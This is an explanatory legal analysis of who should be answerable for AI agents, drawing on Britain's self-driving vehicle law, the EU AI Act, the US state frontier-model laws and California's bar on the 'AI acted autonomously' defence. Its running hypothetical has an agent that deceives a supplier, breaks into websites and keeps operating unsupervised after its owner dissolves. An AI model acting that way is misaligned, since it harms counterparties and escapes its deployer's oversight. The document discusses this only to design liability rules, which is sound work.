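Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government approves both the vehicle and the person responsible for it. The vehicle must pass a self-driving test, which requires it to be able to travel safely and legally while its own equipment controls it and no individual is watching with a view to stepping in. The government must also ensure that every authorised vehicle has, "at all times", a designated "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to meet its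 obligations.

The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, explains what these conditions might mean in practice. A company or individual with unspent convictions for serious or relevant offences would not be of good repute. Good financial standing means having enough money to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator's demands and pay any penalties or redress. The entity might prove this with a bank balance, an overdraft facility or insurance, in proportion to the number of vehicles it puts on the road. To show competence, it might submit a safety management system that sets out who does what and what skills they need.

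In exchange, the human driver gives up some responsibility. When a self-driving feature that requires a person on board is switched on, that person becomes the "user-in-charge", who under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* does not commit an offence through the way the vehicle drives. The authorised entity faces civil sanctions instead, according to the government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024). The user-in-charge must still stay awake, sober and in the driving seat. If the vehicle issues a proper request to take over, they become responsible again when the time allowed runs out, even if they ignored the request. The immunity does not cover unpaid tolls, or people who tamper with the equipment so that the feature works where it should not.

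Some vehicles will carry only passengers, or nobody. For these journeys the Act provides for a licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", who must meet the same three conditions as the entity and must detect and respond to problems on the way. If a driverless taxi stops across a junction because its software misread the traffic lights, the operator has to notice and get it moved, and the entity has to correct the software. One company can hold both roles.

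The Act also deals with the other conditions for a useful controller, that outsiders can find it and that it can pay. A public register lists the entity, and an authorisation takes effect only when the government enters it there. The law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *Shaping the future of automated vehicles*, notes that both the entity and the operator will need business insurance as well as motor insurance. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured drivers, will be the insurer of last resort.

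The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits even one traffic infraction, and can suspend it on suspicion while it investigates. In urgent cases it can act first and hear the entity's objections afterwards. If the entity has ceased to exist or can no longer receive a notice, Schedule 1 to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* allows the government to suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing its decision instead of notifying a particular person. Under a similar scheme, the government could have withdrawn the authorisation of D's agent after D went bankrupt, if it had noticed the bankruptcy.

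No vehicle has an authorised entity yet, because the main part of the Act is not in force. The government may not authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In a ministerial statement of 17 June, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) put a draft out for consultation and said that the final version would go to Parliament in 2027. The remaining consultation on the wider framework should follow around the turn of the year, according to the trade association techUK (*Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, 2026). The government plans to complete the work in 2027, three years after the Act passed (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*).

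One part is already in force. Since 15 May 2026, companies have been able to apply for permits to carry passengers in automated vehicles, including in trials without a safety driver. *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (London Assembly Transport Committee, 2026) explains that the government grants the permits but needs Transport for London's consent for services in London. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reported on 4 September that no operator had finished even the first stage of the process in London. Uber and the British company Wayve had begun taking paying passengers the day before, but under an ordinary minicab licence. That licence requires a licensed driver, who stays legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software drives. Responsibility remains with the driver if nobody has accepted it under the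 new scheme.

### Could the same scheme work for AI agents?

Interface proposes applying the logic of the British Act to AI agents, using five levels of autonomy. At levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to the developers and integrators. At level 5, where the agent decides and acts with minimal human involvement, the developers and integrators bear more responsibility than the user. The aim is for responsibility to follow control, as it does when a driver becomes a user-in-charge.

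The comparison works best for an agent that runs on its seller's servers. The seller can update it, watch it and switch it off, much as the authorised entity can with a car's software. It works less well for an agent built on downloaded weights. D's agent might reach level 5, but moving responsibility from D to A would then give it to someone who, unlike D, cannot stop the agent. Interface's definition of "developer" covers several companies, so a statute would still have to choose between them.

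AI agents differ from self-driving cars in two further ways. Whether a car is driving itself usually depends on whether a particular feature is on, and the Act requires the authorisation to specify how to switch that feature on and off. An agent has no comparable moment of handover, since its user may approve some actions, ignore others and leave halfway through. AI agents also change more often. The Department for Transport is still asking when a software update should require a new authorisation for a car, and that question would be harder to answer for a product like C's, which depends on a model that someone else may modify at any time.

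Suspending a vehicle's authorisation does not physically stop the vehicle. The Act requires measures to reduce the risk that people unknowingly use a vehicle after its authorisation has lapsed, and it relies on those people, once they know, to drive the car themselves or leave it parked. An unattended AI agent would carry on unless somebody had set up a technical switch to stop it when its legal permission lapsed.

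Still, a permit requirement helps regulators act quickly, because they don't have to find out whose system it is. California also requires permits for driverless cars. LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's vehicles from motorways after several incidents, including one on 5 November 2026 in which three of its cars drove into a construction zone. Waymo itself suspended motorway rides in every American area where it had offered them.

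### The five companies under each test

Suppose that D's agent deceives a supplier at three in the morning while nobody at D is watching. The four tests give these results:

| Test | Whom it names | When it names nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Decides purposes and means (GDPR) | D; also C, if C uses the data for its own ends | The agent handles no personal data, or an individual runs it for purely private reasons |
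| Controls the risk and benefits (2020 draft) | D as frontend operator; C as backend operator, if it keeps developing and supporting the agent | Nobody benefits from the agent any longer and nobody maintains it |
| Uses the system (UNCITRAL) | D | The harm has nothing to do with a contract, or the user no longer exists |
| Accepted responsibility in advance (the British scheme, applied to agents) | Whoever applied and qualified: probably C as the entity, and D or a specialist firm as the operator | Nobody applied, in which case running the agent is unlawful |

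A and B do not appear in the table, although they trained and modified the model. A could have been a backend operator under the 2020 draft if it had kept the weights on its own servers and gone on developing the model for its customers. It avoids designation by publishing the weights and doing nothing more. That is reasonable if the purpose is to find someone who can stop the agent, because A cannot. It is worse for the victim, because A may be the only one of the five companies with much money.

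E is missing too, even though it can cut the agent off. Under the GDPR it is a processor. It would not have been a backend operator under the 2020 draft, because it provides an essential service but does not define the agent's features. There is good reason to leave E out, because a controller's duties would require it to monitor what all its customers do with their rented machines. But a regulator who wants the agent stopped immediately may need to order E to do it, even if the statute does not make E a controller.

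Now suppose D has gone bankrupt and dissolved, but the hosting is paid until December. The GDPR test and the user rule no longer lead to D. The 2020 draft leads to C if C is still maintaining the agent. Under prior authorisation, C would remain the entity, but the agent would have no operator to oversee it, so nobody could lawfully let it run unattended.

### How well the tests work

Prior authorisation gives the most certainty, because the controller's name is in a register before the system runs. The user rule is also fairly certain in simple cases, as D can hardly deny that it used the agent to buy stock. The GDPR test and the 2020 definitions depend on how much influence each company had, which is easy to dispute. In a case about cookies, Wirtschaftsakademie and the regulator waited more than six years for the Court to decide whether the company was a controller. A decision that slow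 would come too late to settle who must switch off an agent that is emptying bank accounts.

The GDPR test is the hardest of the three descriptive tests to escape by rewriting contracts, since courts consider what each company actually did. The 2020 draft would have been easier to avoid. C could have stopped being a backend operator by selling the agent and never updating it, which would also have left known faults uncorrected. Kolt noted a version of this problem with liability based on control, where a company gains legally by having less control. Under the user rule, D could set up a subsidiary with no assets and have it run the agent. The British conditions on repute and money are meant to exclude such companies, so the main way to avoid them is to run a system without authorisation. That is difficult with a car, which has to appear on public roads, and much easier with an agent on a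 rented server.

None of the descriptive tests requires the person it names to be able to stop the system. Fashion ID could remove the button from its website, and the education company could delete its fan page, but neither could do anything about the rest of Facebook. Someone who writes to a public blockchain cannot undo even their own entry. The British Act does better because a company must show that it is competent before it becomes the entity.

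All four tests can fail to identify a controller, but the consequences differ. Under a descriptive test, the absence of a controller breaks no law, so the system keeps running and the victim bears the loss. Under prior authorisation, the absence of a controller is a reason to stop the system. This seems to be the strongest argument for requiring authorisation where an AI system could do serious damage.

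Requiring authorisation for every chatbot and shopping assistant would be a poor rule. Britain has needed years to set up a scheme for one kind of machine, and the Department for Transport warns that the procedure should not limit competition. Authorisation also needs a descriptive rule as a fallback, because people will run unauthorised systems and somebody has to answer for those too. That person is the driver for a car, and the closest equivalent for an AI agent is the deployer, who would answer for it roughly as a keeper answers for an animal.

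### One controller or several?

The European Parliament took its two kinds of operator from an expert group that advised the Commission in 2019. The experts wanted strict liability to fall on whichever operator had more control over the risk, but the Parliament made all the operators liable together. The GDPR is closer to the Parliament's approach, since a person harmed by joint controllers can generally claim full compensation from any of them that is responsible for the harm.

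The best argument for a single controller is that a duty to act works badly when several people share it. Suppose that C and D both have to stop the agent if it starts deceiving suppliers. C assumes that D is reading the logs, and D assumes that C will call if something goes wrong, so neither acts and both have a plausible excuse. If the duty is D's alone, D knows that it must arrange for someone to monitor the agent at all hours, and a regulator knows whom to contact. D can then demand information, a working off switch and a promise of compensation from C before it buys the agent. International agreements on nuclear accidents likewise make the operator of the plant exclusively liable, so that victims need not investigate its suppliers.

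That argument assumes that D can bargain. Interface points out that companies at the end of the chain often bear an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less power in contract negotiations. A small wholesaler is unlikely to get special terms from a large software company.

The best argument for joint responsibility is that a law that designates a single controller may pick the wrong one, or the controller may disappear. Knowledge of an agent's faults is spread among A, B, C and D, and a company with no legal responsibility has little reason to share what it knows. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible but also give others in the chain duties based on what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. Joint liability also protects victims if D goes bankrupt, because C may still be able to compensate them.

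These arguments concern different duties. If five companies must all pay, the victim needs only one of them to have money, so adding companies makes payment more likely. Adding companies to a duty to stop the agent may make it less likely that anyone does, because each can wait for the others. A statute could therefore give one controller the duty to supervise and stop the system, and make the other companies that shaped the risk share the duty to pay. Two parties can work as well as one if the law clearly assigns each a different job. The British Act already partly divides duties by task, making the entity responsible for whether the vehicle can drive safely and the operator responsible for what happens on a particular journey.

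## Whom do the AI laws already passed make responsible?

The main AI laws passed so far assign responsibility to whoever fits a legal description, without requiring anyone to accept it in advance. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's duties depend mainly on whether it supplies an AI system or uses one. In California, New York and Illinois, a company's duties depend on whether it trained a very large model. The two approaches give quite different results for the five companies behind D's agent.

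### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, for money or free. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of a deployer. Importers and distributors, who bring other companies' systems to the EU market, have separate roles.

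So A is the provider of a general-purpose model, C is the provider of the agent, and D remains the deployer. Someone who runs an agent at home for fun is not a deployer, so the person behind the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh might have had no duties under the Act even if they had lived in Europe.

A deployer's duties depend on the system's purpose. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as lifts. The deployer of a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and must suspend its use if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. D's agent, which orders lemons, is not high-risk, so although D is its deployer, the Act does not oblige D to watch it or be able to stop it.

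The high-risk duties have not started yet either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For safety components, they start in August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when technical standards and guidance were ready, but the legislators preferred fixed dates, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains.

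Other parts of the Act already apply. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since 2 August 2025. According to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL, providers and deployers of certain systems have also had transparency duties since 2 August 2026, such as telling people when they are dealing with an AI. A supplier who chats with D's agent should therefore learn that it is an AI, but not necessarily whose it is.

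### When somebody else becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which shows the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else can become the provider of a high-risk system after the original provider has sold it. They can put their own name or trademark on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

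Suppose D tells its purchasing agent to rank job applicants. C sold the agent for commercial negotiation. D has changed the agent's purpose to hiring, which is a high-risk use, so D becomes its provider. D must now produce the technical documentation and have the system assessed against the Act's requirements. C is no longer the provider of that system, but it remains the provider of the agents its other customers use.

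D knows very little about how the agent works, so the Omnibus requires C to give D enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell D about known limitations and failure modes, and allow D targeted access for testing. This is a sensible response to the problem Reed and colleagues describe, that knowledge of a system's faults tends to stay with the companies that built it.

But C owes D none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its agent into a high-risk system, which it can do with a sentence in every contract. D would then have a provider's duties but not the knowledge needed to carry them out, and its only lawful course might be to stop using the agent for hiring. That result is reasonable if D obeys the law, but if D carries on anyway, C has no duty under this article to help, even though it is the only company able to correct the agent's faults.

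The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the companies that supply its parts, covering information, technical access and other help. People who publish tools under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If C sold a high-risk agent built on B's model, it would need a written agreement with B. C would probably struggle to get one from a pseudonymous developer who uploaded the weights and may never reply to an email.

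It is also hard to decide which modifications are "substantial". The Act's definition roughly covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. AI systems change often. If D adjusts the agent's instructions every week, it may be unclear when D became the provider. According to CERRE, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, was still writing guidelines on the subject in June 2026.

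### Providers outside the EU

A provider in California may be easy to identify but beyond a European regulator's reach. Friedl (2025) notes that the EU AI Act therefore requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative in the EU, as several older EU laws do.

Under *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general purpose AI models*, the authorities may contact the representative instead of the provider about any compliance matter, but the representative cannot switch the model off. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. This warns the AI Office but leaves it without a European contact for the provider when it most needs one.

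Under the EU's AI Act, providers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence need no representative in the EU unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning roughly that it is capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A Californian company that trained its open model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore needs a representative, while one that used 5 × 10²⁴ normally does not. The exemption spares small open-source projects an expense that might otherwise keep them out of Europe, but it also leaves Europeans without a local contact for models whose copies nobody can recall.

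PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the Commission's view that a foreign developer keeps the model provider's duties under the Act when another company builds its model into a product and sells that product in the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. If it has, the duties fall on the company that brought the model in.

### Who answers for a modified model?

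B fine-tuned A's model and published the result. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not settle who must comply when someone modifies a general-purpose model. The European Commission answered that question in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks before the model providers' duties began. The guidelines indicate how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

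Whoever modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since that is hard to judge, the Commission uses computing power as an indicator, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission presumes a significant change if the modification used more than one third as much computing power as the original training.

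Suppose A's original run took 3 × 10²⁵ operations. One third of that is 10²⁵.

- If B uses 10²³ operations, it has used one three-hundredth of the original amount, or 1% of the threshold. B does not become a provider.
- If B uses 2 × 10²⁵, it has used two thirds of the original amount, or twice the threshold. B becomes the provider of a modified model.

In the second case, B's documentation, summary of training data and copyright policy need to cover only what B added. But A's model counts as posing systemic risk because it is above 10²⁵ operations, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* notes that whoever becomes the provider by modifying such a model takes on all the duties that go with systemic risk, including notifying the Commission. A still has duties as the provider of the original model.

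The result also depends on who does the training. If A itself trained its model with another 2 × 10²⁵ operations, there would be no new model or provider, because the Commission treats all further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle (Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025)).

B may not know how much computing power A used, because developers often keep the figure secret. If B can't estimate it either, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. For A's model the fallback is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the true threshold. A modification of 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore make B a provider only if A had kept its figure secret.

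The one-third rule is easy to apply, and it turns very few modifiers into providers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances. But the amount of training is a poor guide to how dangerous a change is. Someone can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests with far less than 10²³ operations. Because the computing threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could still argue that such a modification significantly changed the model's systemic risk, but B would have had little warning.

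Suppose four companies modify A's model one after another, each using 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Together they use 3.6 × 10²⁵, more than A did, but if the Commission judges each modification separately, none of the four is a provider. A would then be the only provider, even though the model in use would hardly resemble the one A made.

### Developers in the American state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*,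 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The three acts share their main definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a frontier developer is a person who has trained one or started to. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting the revenue of companies under common ownership or control. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same computing threshold.

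Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Smaller frontier developers have fewer duties. In New York and Illinois, the penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report about it, but would not face those penalties if it didn't.

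Counting the revenue of related companies is a good precaution, because it keeps a rich company from escaping the larger duties by having a subsidiary with no sales do the training. But the subsidiary is still the developer, and it may have no money to pay a penalty.

These acts also use "deploy" differently from the EU. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines deploying a model as making it available to others. Under this definition, A deploys its model by publishing the weights, but D, which the EU would call the deployer, does not deploy anything. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* noted that the original RAISE Act did not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a class, and the amended act doesn't either.

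It is less clear how the acts apply to modified models. The 10²⁶-operation threshold counts the original training and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose that A used 2 × 10²⁶ operations and B added 10²³. The modified model is above the threshold if A's share counts towards it. But B is probably not a frontier developer in California or New York, because a frontier developer there must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, and B has used a thousandth of it.

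An earlier version of Illinois's bill provided that when an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original developer was not the frontier developer of the modified version, and the modifier was if they met the definition for that version. On 21 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment to delete both provisions (the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026)), and the enacted law does not contain them. A company in A's position therefore cannot rely on such a clause to avoid responsibility for what B did to its model.

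In New York, Hochul seems to have expected original developers to keep some responsibility. Her signing memorandum, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), states that a developer reporting an incident that involves a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its knowledge. This arrangement is fair, but the amended act does not include it.

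### When the developer sells the model

Suppose A trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $2 billion a year, and sells the model outright to a new company, F. F runs the model on its own computers without training it further.

The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, had a rule for this kind of sale. It defined a "large developer" as someone who had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for training such models. If the developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient became the large developer and took over the duties. F would have replaced A as soon as the sale was complete. If A had kept some of the rights, it would have remained responsible, so one of the two would have been responsible at all times.

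The 2026 amendments replaced the whole article and dropped this rule. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that identifies it, and it must renew the statement whenever ownership of the model changes. Illinois has the same requirement. But F has never trained a frontier model, so it is not a frontier developer and has no statement to renew.

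A regulator in either state could instead try using the penalty of $1,000 a day that both acts allow against "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current disclosure "as required by this section". F is certainly a person, and it operates the model. F's lawyers would reply, probably successfully, that the section requires a disclosure only from large frontier developers and that the act never defines a "large frontier model".

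A may still count as a frontier developer after the sale, even though it can no longer stop the model, because California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model. F can stop the model but does not count. If F instead buys the whole company by acquiring its shares, A continues to exist under its new owner and keeps its duties.

| State | Status in December 2026 | If the developer sells the model |
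|---|---|---|
| California | In effect since 1 January 2026 | No rule in the definitions or the developer's duties |
| New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement |
| Illinois | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same |

### Laws that name other parties

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires foreign AI companies above a certain size to designate a local representative if they have no address in the country. As in the EU, this requirement makes a foreign company easier to contact but does not specify who must stop its system.

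Kazakhstan's law on artificial intelligence, signed in November 2025, instead places duties on the owners and holders of AI systems. This suits a sale much better than a rule based on training, because F becomes an owner by buying the model. It works less well with published weights, since thousands of people may hold copies of the same model, and the authorities must still find the person whose copy caused the harm.

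### The five companies under European and American law

Suppose A, a Californian company, trained a model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations and published the weights under an open-source licence. B then trained the model further, using another 10²³ operations. C sells the resulting agent in Europe and the United States, and D uses it to order stock.

| Company | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois |
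|---|---|---|
| A, developer | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk; needs a representative in the EU | Not covered, because it used less than 10²⁶ operations |
| B, modifier | Not a provider; would be one if it had used 2 × 10²⁵ | Not covered in either case |
| C, seller of the agent | Provider of the agent | Not covered, because it trained nothing |
| D, deployer | Deployer, with few duties while the use is not high-risk | Not covered |
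| E, host | No role as a host | Not covered |

No one in the table has any duties under the American laws. Even if B had used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total would have been 5 × 10²⁵, half the threshold in the state laws. If A had trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and earned $2 billion, it would have been a large frontier developer, but the other four rows would have stayed the same. These laws base duties on training, so D, the company best placed to stop the agent, has none because it has not trained anything.

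The European column lists more duties, but it does not name a controller for this agent either. A must document its model and manage its risks, and C must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine. No one has a duty under the Act to stop the agent. From December 2027, D would have such a duty if it used the agent for hiring. It is strange that the duty would apply to hiring but not to an agent that can spend unlimited sums of money.

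### When the company with the duties no longer exists

Suppose D repurposed its agent for hiring, became the provider and then dissolved. Article 25 ended C's role as provider when D took over, and it does not make C the provider again if D disappears. D was also the deployer, so the agent now has neither a provider nor a deployer, though it may still be ranking applicants for whoever bought D's recruitment business. That buyer becomes the new deployer if it uses the agent under its own authority, but there is no new deployer if nobody has noticed that the agent is running.

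Article 18 of the AI Act requires each EU country to determine how a high-risk system's technical documentation will stay available to the authorities if the provider goes bankrupt or ceases its activity. The documents can help anyone who later has to work out what the system does, but no one takes over the provider's duty to monitor or correct it.

A failing developer can fall outside the American rules before it dissolves. If A's revenue falls from $600 million in 2027 to $100 million in 2028, A stops being a large frontier developer at the start of 2029. Its duty to maintain a safety framework then ends, though its model may still be in use. If A later goes bankrupt and the liquidator sells the weights to F, F is in the same position as any other buyer who has trained nothing. The transfer rule in the first RAISE Act would have covered that sale if F had acquired all the rights.

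### The case for high thresholds

Legislators left out smaller companies on purpose. In the findings of California's act, the legislature says it aims to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Writing a safety framework, testing a model for catastrophic risks and paying for an audit may take a team of specialists. A company that spends billions of dollars on training can afford one, but a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model cannot. If the law required this work of hobbyists, they would probably stop publishing their models or publish them anonymously.

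The legislature concedes in the same findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a developer. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would then have to enact.

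Supporters of thresholds can also point out that companies below them must still obey other laws. New York's act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both leave duties under those laws unchanged. If D's agent deceives a supplier in Chicago, the supplier can sue D under the ordinary law of contract or negligence. On this view, the frontier laws add special duties for a few unusually dangerous products, much as the law on nuclear plants adds to the general law on accidents, and nobody should expect them to cover a wholesaler.

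That defence is convincing for audits and safety frameworks, but much less so for who must be able to stop a system. D can give its name and keep a working off switch at little expense, whether the model behind its agent took 10²³ or 10²⁶ operations to train. A legislature could therefore keep the high thresholds for the expensive duties and designate a controller in advance for any agent that can move money or enter other people's computers, whereas general law would identify the controller only after the harm.

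## What is gained by barring the defence that the AI acted on its own?

General law can apply to D even where the AI laws do not, but a sued company may still try to blame the AI. Air Canada tried this in *Moffatt*, decided in February 2024, and failed. According to Mondaq, its chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares (discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family), and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity".

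American legislators have since tried to block such arguments. California has barred the argument, and four other states have declared that an AI system can never be a legal person. Bills in Missouri and in Congress would go further by specifying who is responsible instead.

### California's AB 316

California's Assembly Bill 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the state Assembly gave its final approval by 78 votes to 0. The bill added one short section to the Civil Code. It applies when a plaintiff sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the defendant may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

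The section covers A, B, C and D. It probably doesn't cover E, which only rents out computers. The section leaves every other defence in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Amendments made a week before the final vote clarified this (California Legislature, 2025).

Suppose the supplier that D's agent deceived sues D in California. D cannot argue that the lie was the agent's decision and therefore not D's doing. D can still argue that it took reasonable care, that no sensible wholesaler would have expected the agent to lie, or that C designed the agent badly. AB 316 does not create strict liability, so the supplier still has to prove negligence or some other ordinary ground.

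A defendant who may no longer argue that the AI acted on its own may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it did, and the same evidence will often support both arguments. The makers of the Law Commission's household robot would probably win in California too, because their defence is that they took every reasonable precaution, which they can argue without mentioning the robot's autonomy.

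The section has some effect. A defendant may ask the court to consider the fault of "any other person or entity", and an AI agent is probably neither, so a jury could divide the blame between C and D but not assign any to the agent. Mondaq also predicts that companies will keep better records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, which they will need for the remaining defences. But it calls the barred defence "always legally questionable" and says courts would probably have rejected it anyway.

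AB 316 also does not help a plaintiff who must prove what the defendant knew. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access statute and its unfair competition law, arguing that the company can't escape liability by claiming that "an AI did it". Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that computer-crime laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct. A company whose agents broke into a website can say that nobody at the company knew about it. AB 316 probably permits this reply, because the company is denying part of the plaintiff's case and could make the same argument if the agents had followed a badly written instruction.

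### The victim needs a defendant first

Barring the defence makes no difference if the victim can't find anyone to sue. A defence is a reply to a claim, and to bring a claim the victim needs someone to name in it and a way to deliver the court papers.

Suppose that D's agent negotiates from an anonymous account. The supplier knows that it has been deceived but doesn't know that D exists. In a Californian court, D could not argue that the agent acted on its own. But the supplier is in Rajagopalan's third category, with nobody to sue, so no defence is ever raised.

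AB 316 does not fully meet even the first of the four conditions, that the law names someone in advance. It lists almost everyone in the chain without choosing which of them must supervise the agent. It also applies only after harm has occurred, so it gives nobody a duty to stop a running agent, and it does not require anyone to have money or insurance. This is hardly a criticism of the legislature, which was dealing with defendants like Air Canada that were easy to identify.

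### Bans on legal personality

Idaho passed the first ban on legal personality for AI in 2022, in a law that also excluded animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports that North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and that Tennessee had joined them by September 2026. The bans have little immediate effect because AI systems had no legal personality anyway. Their main purpose is to stop judges from recognising it, as judges might otherwise do because American courts partly make law through their decisions. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* reports that the Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's ban as a breach of the separation of powers.

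Barring the defence would defeat Air Canada's argument at once, but it would only rule out the AI as the responsible party. Even if a state declares that D's agent is not a person, the supplier still has to find D.

Gervais and Nay would not give AI systems legal personality either, but they rely on attribution, the rules by which courts treat one party's conduct as another's. They separate a system's legal status from the question of who answers for what it does. In American contract law, software can already make a binding contract that no human has reviewed. They explain that the intention the law requires comes from the decision to deploy the software for that purpose. If D's agent orders lemons at three in the morning, while everyone at D is asleep, D intended the purchase in the legal sense when it put the agent to work. They also report experiments on whether agents keep pursuing a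 goal through repeated failures and whether agents devise negotiating strategies that nobody programmed. The experiments matter because attribution is easy when an agent does what its user asked, but much harder when the agent has worked out its own way of doing it.

Lawyers disagree about what kind of attribution applies. Gervais and Nay include *respondeat superior*, the American term for an employer's vicarious liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce rejects this kind of attribution for English law. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. The disagreement makes little difference to a contract, since D is probably bound either way. It matters more for a false statement that causes a loss, because vicarious liability could make D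 pay even if D was careful.

Attribution also requires a person to whom the AI's acts can be attributed, and some scholars think legal personality for AI could be useful where there is no such person. AI Frontiers cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could help. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them. If a court could take these away, the agent might have a reason to obey the law, whether or not it was conscious. On this view, the bans on AI personality are premature because they rule out a remedy that could become useful as agents improve.

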